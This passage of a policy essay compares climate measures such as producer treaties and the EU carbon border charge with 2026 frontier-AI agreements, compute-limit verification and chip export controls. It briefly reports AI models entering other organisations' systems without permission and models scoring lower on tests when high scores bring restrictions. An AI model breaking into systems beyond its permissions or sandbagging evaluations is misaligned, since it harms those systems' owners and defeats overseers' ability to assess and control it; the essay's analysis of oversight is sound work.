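Conservation groups have made similar deals on land. In 1987 Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, in return for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland. In the best-known attempt with oil, the Yasuní-ITT scheme, Ecuador offered to leave oil beneath a national park in exchange for payments from abroad. Harstad told Mongabay (2012) that the analysis had strengthened his belief in such projects. Ecuador abandoned the scheme in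 2013 because donors had paid only a tiny part of what it asked, and later began drilling. Because the scheme failed for lack of money, it provides little evidence about whether purchases would stop leakage.

### A treaty among producers

Producers could also agree to limit their own supply. In the journal *Science* in 2019, nine economists at Norwegian institutions, including Asheim, Fæhn and Harstad, proposed a treaty to do this alongside the Paris Agreement. In *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply-side climate policies*, published by Atlas of Science, they explain that climate policies under the Paris Agreement reduce demand and so make fuel cheaper for countries that do nothing. A limit on supply would push prices back up and encourage investment in clean technology in every country, including those without a climate policy.

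The economists also present the treaty as insurance against the Paris Agreement failing. If the agreement succeeds, demand will be low and many deposits will not be worth extracting anyway, so a promise to leave them in the ground will cost producers little. If it fails, the promise will cost them more but prevent more damage.

Producers might even gain from cutting sales together. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, if every producer sold 10% less, the price would rise by about a third and their total revenue by about a fifth. This could turn some opponents of climate policy into supporters, though importing countries would have reason to object to the higher price.

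The weak point is getting enough producers to take part, because a small group would give up sales while others gained from the higher price. In the first table, leakage is 75% when producers with a tenth of the market cut supply. The economists suggest that rich producing countries begin by banning exploration in areas such as the Arctic, then invite others to make similar promises. No large producer has yet agreed to this.

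### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) deals with industry that moves abroad. European factories must hold permits for their emissions, but the EU has long given many of them free permits so that foreign rivals could not undercut them. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), the EU created the border charge to replace these free permits. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, and the charge has applied in full since January 2026.

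Importers will pay by buying certificates, whose price follows the average auction price of European permits. For imports in the first quarter of 2026, the price was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. Argus Media calculated a second-quarter price of €75.28 in *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026). Importers can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad, and Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the rules explicitly include Turkey's permit system.

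Suppose a factory outside the EU emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel. At the first-quarter price, the importer would owe about €151. If the factory had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer would owe about €111. The bill is lower for now, because the EU reduces it to match the free permits that European producers still receive. The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives a foreign government a reason to price carbon itself, since it then keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. This is a milder form of pressure than the tariff on all imports in Nordhaus's climate club.

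The original charge raises the cost of steel in Europe but not of imported goods made from steel, so a manufacturer could avoid it by moving its factory abroad and shipping the finished product to Europe. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028 (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). Most of these products are almost 80% steel and aluminium.

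A product qualifies if carbon accounts for at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The change should raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The Council and the Parliament still have to adopt it formally. The deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). These exemptions could weaken the charge in a crisis.

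Norway and Iceland will also apply the charge from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026), so importers will not be able to avoid it by shipping through either country.

Even a perfectly enforced charge would stop only part of the leakage. When European factories use less coal, coal gets cheaper for buyers elsewhere, and the charge does not prevent this. It also applies only to goods sold in Europe, so it does not protect European firms that compete in other markets. A foreign company with one clean steel plant and one dirty one could send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest at home without cutting its emissions. Importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how much leakage the charge prevents.

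## Existing AI agreements and whether they can be checked

Governments and companies made four agreements on frontier AI between September and November 2026. The agreements deal with testing, audits and incident reports. None limits how far developers can scale their models, and none contains a quantity that an outsider could check. By contrast, the European Union can charge importers for the carbon in their steel because a factory can measure its emissions and an outsider can check the figure.

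### What governments and companies agreed

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Of the four agreements, this one comes closest to a limit on scaling, but the leaders named no threshold, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. No signatory promised to make testing mandatory in their own country.

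The Finnish list had 20 countries and the European Commission on the first day, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories include Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the list lacked the home governments of all the leading developers. Britain may still play a larger part, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency.

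The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agree to publish any findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and to create a public store of testing methods and results.

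They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluators. This is the firmest wording in the four agreements, but how strict it is depends on the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI answer mainly to the American government, which has not signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), but Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

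The American government made its own arrangement with the companies. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
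2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The layers cover a company's controls but don't restrict the size of a model or the speed of development. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text mentions possible later laws and that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". It also recounts a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A company could also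 dismiss warnings from an auditor who reports only to people inside it.

A promise without legal force also depends heavily on the people who made it. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, but by 21 November he was its former chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The fourth agreement includes the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, and has the fewest terms. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese State Council published almost the same words, but with "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra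 and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps could matter in an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service for Medicare. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, US officials would have to decide whether to warn Beijing, and Chinese officials whether the warning was true. Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes cites, fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

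US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

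Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This limits how armies use AI, and developers could comply while scaling as fast as before. It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a machine had proposed. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

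| | What it covers | Legal force | Home governments of leading developers | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Testing, standards, incident reports | None | Neither the US nor China | Nothing specified |
| US–China channel | Talks and incident alerts | No formal agreement | Both | Nothing specified |
| White House Accord | Company controls and audits | "Morally binding" | The US | The company's board deals with it |
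| Paris Call | Shared testing, published results, compliance with national standards | None of its own | Neither, though Anthropic and OpenAI signed | National authorities deal with it |

### Why the Paris signatories began with testing

Critics have concentrated on the Paris Call, perhaps because its signatories promised the most. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it has no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every member must stop. Suppose two companies run the same test of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and both find that it raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%. One company treats any rise above 5 percentage points as unacceptable and holds the model back. The other sets its limit at 20 percentage points and releases the model. Without a shared limit, both companies have tested properly,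 published their results and kept their promise.

The signatories argued for starting here partly on grounds of speed, writing that they wanted "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. They also wrote that no state or company could manage the risks alone. They were building on earlier promises, including those made through the G7's Hiroshima process and at the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies each agreed to set their own threshold for intolerable risk.

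A better argument for the signatories' decision to start with common tests is that companies can't share a limit if they measure danger differently, because each would interpret the same number in its own way. Common tests would also reduce uncertainty about where danger begins, which makes cooperation easier. The signatories may therefore be taking the necessary first step.

But an agreement meant as a first step can go unchanged for a long time. The coal alliance's promise still covers only electricity after nine years. Weak terms have not brought everyone in either. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, six weeks after accepting Trump's accord, even though the Call would not have required them to hold back any models. They would presumably find a later version with real limits harder to sign.

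### What a checkable limit would look like

The most detailed plan for an agreement that members could verify comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI and presses countries that stay out with export controls and sanctions.

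Scher and colleagues' plan sets two compute thresholds. A developer may train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ is banned. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute.

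A member would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them do about 1.4 × 10²¹ a day. They would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Matching the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in a month would take some 1,500 chips, worth nearly $50 million. Someone hiding a cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a little illegal training but could not get near the frontier.

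To enforce this, members need to know where the chips are and what they are doing.

**Chip registers.** New chips would be easier to register than existing ones, because a handful of companies make them and members could record each one as it leaves the factory. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence services, power-use data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The register would have to be nearly complete. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and the register included 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for about 65 simultaneous training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. An owner would still have to gather them in one place, with power and cooling, and somebody might notice.

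In a data centre, chips that answer users' questions look the same from outside as chips that train a new model. Scher and colleagues hope engineers will develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips that report which of the two is happening. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access. The group's plan lets the United States and China each gather its own evidence, since neither would rely on the other's word, or perhaps on that of a joint body.

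**Evaluators inside companies.** Inspectors who monitor chips can establish how much a company trains, but not what its models can do or what its researchers are planning. To learn that, outside evaluators would have to work inside the company, test unreleased models, read training records and question staff. Three of the four 2026 agreements call for independent evaluation, but they leave open questions that would decide whether it works, such as who pays the evaluators, whether they may see systems kept for internal use, and whether they can report to a government without the company's permission.

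An evaluator with full access could still misjudge a model, because some models score lower when given information that high scores lead to restrictions. Evaluators might approve such a model if they had only its test scores. Knowing how much computing power went into it would at least let them ask why it performed so badly.

None of these checks needs to be perfect. In the earlier example from Dasdan, cooperation lasts if members have at least a 50% chance of detecting a cheat. If registers, inspections and evaluators each had an independent 30% chance of catching one, any two together would have a 51% chance, and all three would have 66%. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a government that can hide a data centre from the register can probably keep evaluators out of it as well.

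Inspectors verifying an agreement could leak trade or military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, along with losses to industry and some risk that governments will abuse their new powers. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

### Why coal plants are easier to watch

Nobody inspects the members of the coal alliance, but this has mostly not mattered because coal plants are hard to hide. Even South Korea's large coal fleet has only 61 plants. Commercial satellites can photograph each plant's chimneys, coal yard and, usually, steam plume. Grid operators record how much electricity it generates, and neighbours can smell it.

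A large data centre is almost as conspicuous as a coal plant. The biggest use about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and even the fastest builders need months to put one up. A coalition could count them from space, much as it counts coal plants. But a coal plant generating power without carbon capture is what its owner promised to end, whereas a data centre running at full power may be within the rules. Compliance depends on the software it runs, and the owner can switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one in an afternoon.

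Smaller sites are even harder to detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so power records would not reveal them.

Like the coal alliance, the four agreements of 2026 therefore have no inspectors, and they cover an activity that outsiders can't see. A breach of the White House Accord would probably become public only if the company disclosed it or an employee talked. Some companies have voluntarily disclosed incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also described incidents in testing, according to Mascellino.

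### When better algorithms outrun the limit

The most serious objection to a compute threshold is that it measures computing power, while the danger comes from capability. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, the permitted cluster of 16 chips could soon train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

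| Years after the agreement | Training needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model of today | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About two years |
| 2 | 10²³ FLOP | About ten weeks |
| 4 | 10²² FLOP | About a week |

After four years, a developer could train the model without permission, since 10²² FLOP is the lower threshold. Members could keep cutting the thresholds, but they would also have to cut the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites, and more laboratories and universities would need inspectors. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) therefore treats a compute limit as a way to slow AI development but not to pause it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models the limit allows.

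Scher and colleagues agree that this is a weakness. They propose restricting research as well, including some work on algorithms, and verifying the restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This seems the least convincing part of the plan. Members can count chips, but an algorithm may be an idea in one researcher's head or a few pages of notes. Many democracies would also resist telling scientists what they may not study. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on many chips, so a limit on computing power would probably slow their progress even without a ban on research.

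A low threshold also allows more time before better algorithms make it possible to train dangerous models below it. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a thousandfold margin, which would last six years if the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling tenfold every two years, or twelve if the agreement halved that pace. But if the danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin would last only two years at the current pace.

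An alternative to limiting computing power is to limit capabilities directly, which the leaders behind the Call for Control seem to have in mind with their "capability thresholds". But evaluators can test a model only after a developer has trained at least a version of it and holds the weights, whereas members can check computing power before training begins. Members could use both, with a compute limit to decide what developers may train and capability tests to decide whether they can safely raise it.

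### How a limit would end

Members of the coal alliance promise to permanently stop burning coal for power, so they do not need to agree on when the promise ends. Few governments would accept a permanent limit on AI, because they expect great benefits from it once it is safe. Most advocates therefore propose a temporary limit, but they have written little about who would decide when it ends, or how. Finke's paper is about this question.

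Finke imagines China and the members of NATO agreeing on a limit for the computing power used in training, which they could then raise in stages as conditions are met. In Finke's rough order of importance, a good condition would reflect the real level of risk, leave governments enough freedom to change their minds, let members tell when they had met it, and preferably have worked in earlier treaties. Finke bases this order on the assumption that governments that had agreed to a limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

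Finke looked at older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none with specific criteria for declaring its work finished. Their provisions on ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early. If a treaty has no exit clause, a country normally cannot leave under international law unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks the most likely such change for an AI agreement would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

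The simplest way to end the limit is to set a date after which members vote on whether to continue it. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last year buying chips and preparing very large training runs, much as fuel producers may sell faster when they expect demand to be cut in the future.

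Another option is to let a council of experts decide when the risk has fallen enough. This could be more accurate, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept, and those that feared being overruled might not join. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems set in advance. Companies would then work to meet the wording of the list, whether or not that made their models safe.

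Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, with an organisation created at the start to work out the conditions for easing it afterwards. As under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, but here it would have to give four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders so far have needed about that long to build a data centre. If an outsider obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building, a member that gave notice that day would be free of the limit by the time the data centre was ready. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Members could accept a longer one if they could track chips outside the coalition, because they would have earlier warning of such a project.

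Governments could find it easier to join an agreement limiting AI development if the limit has a clear end. Suppose the limit costs a government 4 units a year in lost growth and is worth 6 units a year in avoided danger for as long as AI is unsafe. There is an even chance that researchers will make AI safe after five years. Otherwise, it stays unsafe for the full 20 years the government is considering. If the limit lasts 20 years regardless, it costs 80 units. It is worth 30 if researchers succeed and 120 if they don't, an average of 75, so the government refuses to join. If the limit ends once AI is safe, the government gains 10 in the first case and 40 in the second, an average of 25, so it joins.

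The example assumes that members can tell when AI has become safe, and Finke's new organisation would have to work out how. If it declared AI safe too soon, the limit would end while the danger remained. Early withdrawal is another weakness. A government could use its four months' notice to prepare its data centres, then start a huge training run the day after it left. The notice would protect the other members only if inspectors kept their access until the last day and the others could respond before the run finished.

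## Leakage in AI development

In AI, leakage is the part of a coalition's slowdown that outsiders undo by building more capable models than they would have built otherwise.

No coalition has limited its own members' training, so nobody has measured leakage directly. The best evidence comes from US, Dutch and Japanese controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. These controls can show how well a small group can restrict a supply, but not what outsiders would do if the leading developers stopped, because the members' own developers keep scaling.

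### What could move

Relocations of data centres and companies would be the easiest to see. If members capped training runs, a developer could rent computing power in a country outside the coalition or move its headquarters there. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit the spread of data centres with a rule that sorted countries into tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), approved cloud companies would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in the top tier (the United States and close allies) and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A company with a million chips could have placed 250,000 in the second tier, spread over at least four countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

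Chips can also move outside a coalition, partly through the market. The US government has debated whether to let Nvidia sell its B30A chip to China. The American think tank IFP warned that if chipmakers could not raise output quickly, chips sold to China would be unavailable to customers elsewhere. Conversely, if a coalition capped training, its developers would need fewer chips, and outsiders could buy the rest more cheaply, as they do with coal when some countries burn less of it. Members would need export controls alongside the cap to prevent this, much as limits on mining coal support limits on burning it.

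Researchers can also leave and take their knowledge with them. A strict cap might drive out the most ambitious first, and few democracies would stop them from leaving.

Knowledge moves most easily because copying does not use it up. Any developer can read a published method or download an openly released model, and nobody can recall either. Outsiders can also train their models on the outputs of a leading developer's models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by doing this on a large scale. Anthropic competes with those developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

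### How the chip coalition formed and changed

The United States began alone, restricting sales to Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted all chips above a certain performance, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. It also restricted chipmaking machines, but Dutch and Japanese companies made machines that China could buy instead. If the United States had continued alone, American toolmakers would have lost sales while China lost little. Washington therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to join, and each introduced its own licensing rules in 2023. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips.

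The early US limits on chip exports to China were loose. A year after the October 2022 rules, SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* reported that Huawei had a new chip made in China and that Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and China bought almost $18 billion worth.

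Since then the American rules have changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

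The Commerce Department issued a new interim rule on 19 November 2026, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) treats as part of an American escalation. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. According to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American AI companies acted that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of model outputs.

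A Chinese company that based its plans on the rules in any given month would have had to change those plans within a year. This uncertainty gives it a reason to invest in Chinese chips even when it can buy American ones.

### How many chips still reached China

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch used two methods. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. Second, it estimated how many sellers worked in China's grey market and how much each one sold, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

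The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 if they detect 80% of smuggling and 1 million if they detect 10%.

Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nanos and colleagues rely more on trade and supply chain data, and find that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling.

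Some evidence of leakage comes from public trade data. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips.

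Calculating a leakage rate requires guessing how many chips China would have had without controls. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had about 2 million, including about 1.3 million that it had imported legally or made itself.

| China's share of world computing power without controls (assumed) | What China would have had | Removed by the controls | Share of this restored by smuggling |
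|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.1 million | 21% |
| 10% | 2.2 million | 0.9 million | 73% |

China may have made some of its own chips only because of the controls. Counting those as leakage would raise both rates.

The table also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Grunewald explains that renting was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast, published before the November rule, that China's rented computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Like the coal alliance, whose promise leaves out steel and cement, the chip coalition lost much of its effect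 through activity its rules allowed.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States tried to bring more countries into this effort. Its State Department lists ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The *Financial Times* had first reported nine, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

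The pact is part of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership less than a year old. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members called a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security. The new signatories went further and agreed on two kinds of assets to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and know-how that could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups.

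The signatories of a US-led declaration on AI supply chain security did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding limit on exports to China, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days, though some EU governments worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

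The declaration's membership closes only some of the gaps in the chip controls. Singapore, a hub for the chip trade, signed, but Malaysia and Indonesia, which stand out in the trade figures, did not. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, did not sign either. Members that follow the declaration would share information and enforce existing rules better, which might raise the chance of detecting a diverted shipment. The declaration would not by itself make any currently legal sale illegal.

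The pact is also a poor model for a coalition of restraint. Two of its working groups will promote AI through policies that favour innovation and wider use in industry, and no member promised to slow its own developers. Jiji Press, in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), described the signing as a message to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. Beijing would probably be less willing to accept safety limits from a group it sees this way.

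### Have the controls slowed China or sped up its substitutes?

Those who think the controls worked point to how little computing power China can make. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. Anthropic cites a similar figure of 4% for 2026 and a forecast of 2% for 2027. Anthropic argues that China still cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

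*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study the gap in computing power between China and the US. Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also complained that a shortage of chips holds them back.

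Others think the controls created a protected market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI server chips in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%, from about 95% in 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, though many had defects and they were spread among different developers.

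Chinese companies' rising share of their home chip market does not prove that the export controls helped them, because the controls also reduced Nvidia's sales there. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and local companies sell 5. If local sales double to 10 while Nvidia's fall to 13, the local share rises to more than 40%, but China gets far fewer chips than before. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, which is stronger evidence about China's position today but reveals little about how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. Anthropic notes that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls began.

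Both readings could be right at different times. Suppose controls cut an outsider's yearly chip supply from 100 units to 30, but also push it to build its own chip industry, so that its supply grows by 60% a year instead of 30%. Its supply would be lower than it would have been without controls until the sixth year, and higher after that. Such controls would help if members needed only a few years, but do harm if they needed ten.

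Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between the readings:

- **Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's.** A fall to 2% in 2027 would suggest that the substitutes are not catching up. A steady rise over several years, especially with better memory and fewer defects, would suggest that they are.
- **What Chinese developers buy when they are free to choose.** If they still prefer Nvidia's chips, the local ones are not yet real substitutes. The small number of H200s that arrived cannot answer this, because both governments may have restricted the trade.
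- **What happens after the November 2026 measures.** Parekh puts the American lead in models at nine months, up from three to six. If it keeps growing while the new limits hold, the controls probably matter. If Chinese developers keep pace with far fewer foreign chips, they have found another way.

### Why a small leak can be harmless or decisive

A coalition can make up for coal leakage by cutting more, since each tonne does about the same harm whoever burns it. At a leakage rate of 20%, members can achieve a net cut of 100 tonnes by cutting 125.

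AI capability does not add up across developers. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and leaked chips and methods raise an outsider's best model by 30. The leak does little harm if the outsider would otherwise have reached 60, since its model now reaches only 90. If it would otherwise have reached 80, its model now reaches 110, and members cannot remove that danger by holding their own models further below 100.

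The risk from smuggled chips depends heavily on whether one developer gets most of them. Suppose, as before, that 10²⁷ operations are enough to train a dangerous model. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, about 130,000 of them could perform that many operations in three months. Even if the controls stopped 80% of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, 132,000 chips would still get through. One developer with all of them could do the training run in three months. If 13 developers had about 10,000 each, any one of them would need more than three years.

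For loss of control, coalition members would learn more from the size of the largest group of chips that any one outsider controls than from the total that outsiders control. A coalition that reported leakage only as a percentage could call a leak small until it was too late to prevent a loss of control. A percentage is still a reasonable measure of leakage for harms such as fraud.

### When outsiders slow down with the leader

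Some of those outside a coalition would slow down if the leader did, because they copy from it. Coal use has no such dependence, since a country can burn coal whether or not its neighbours do.

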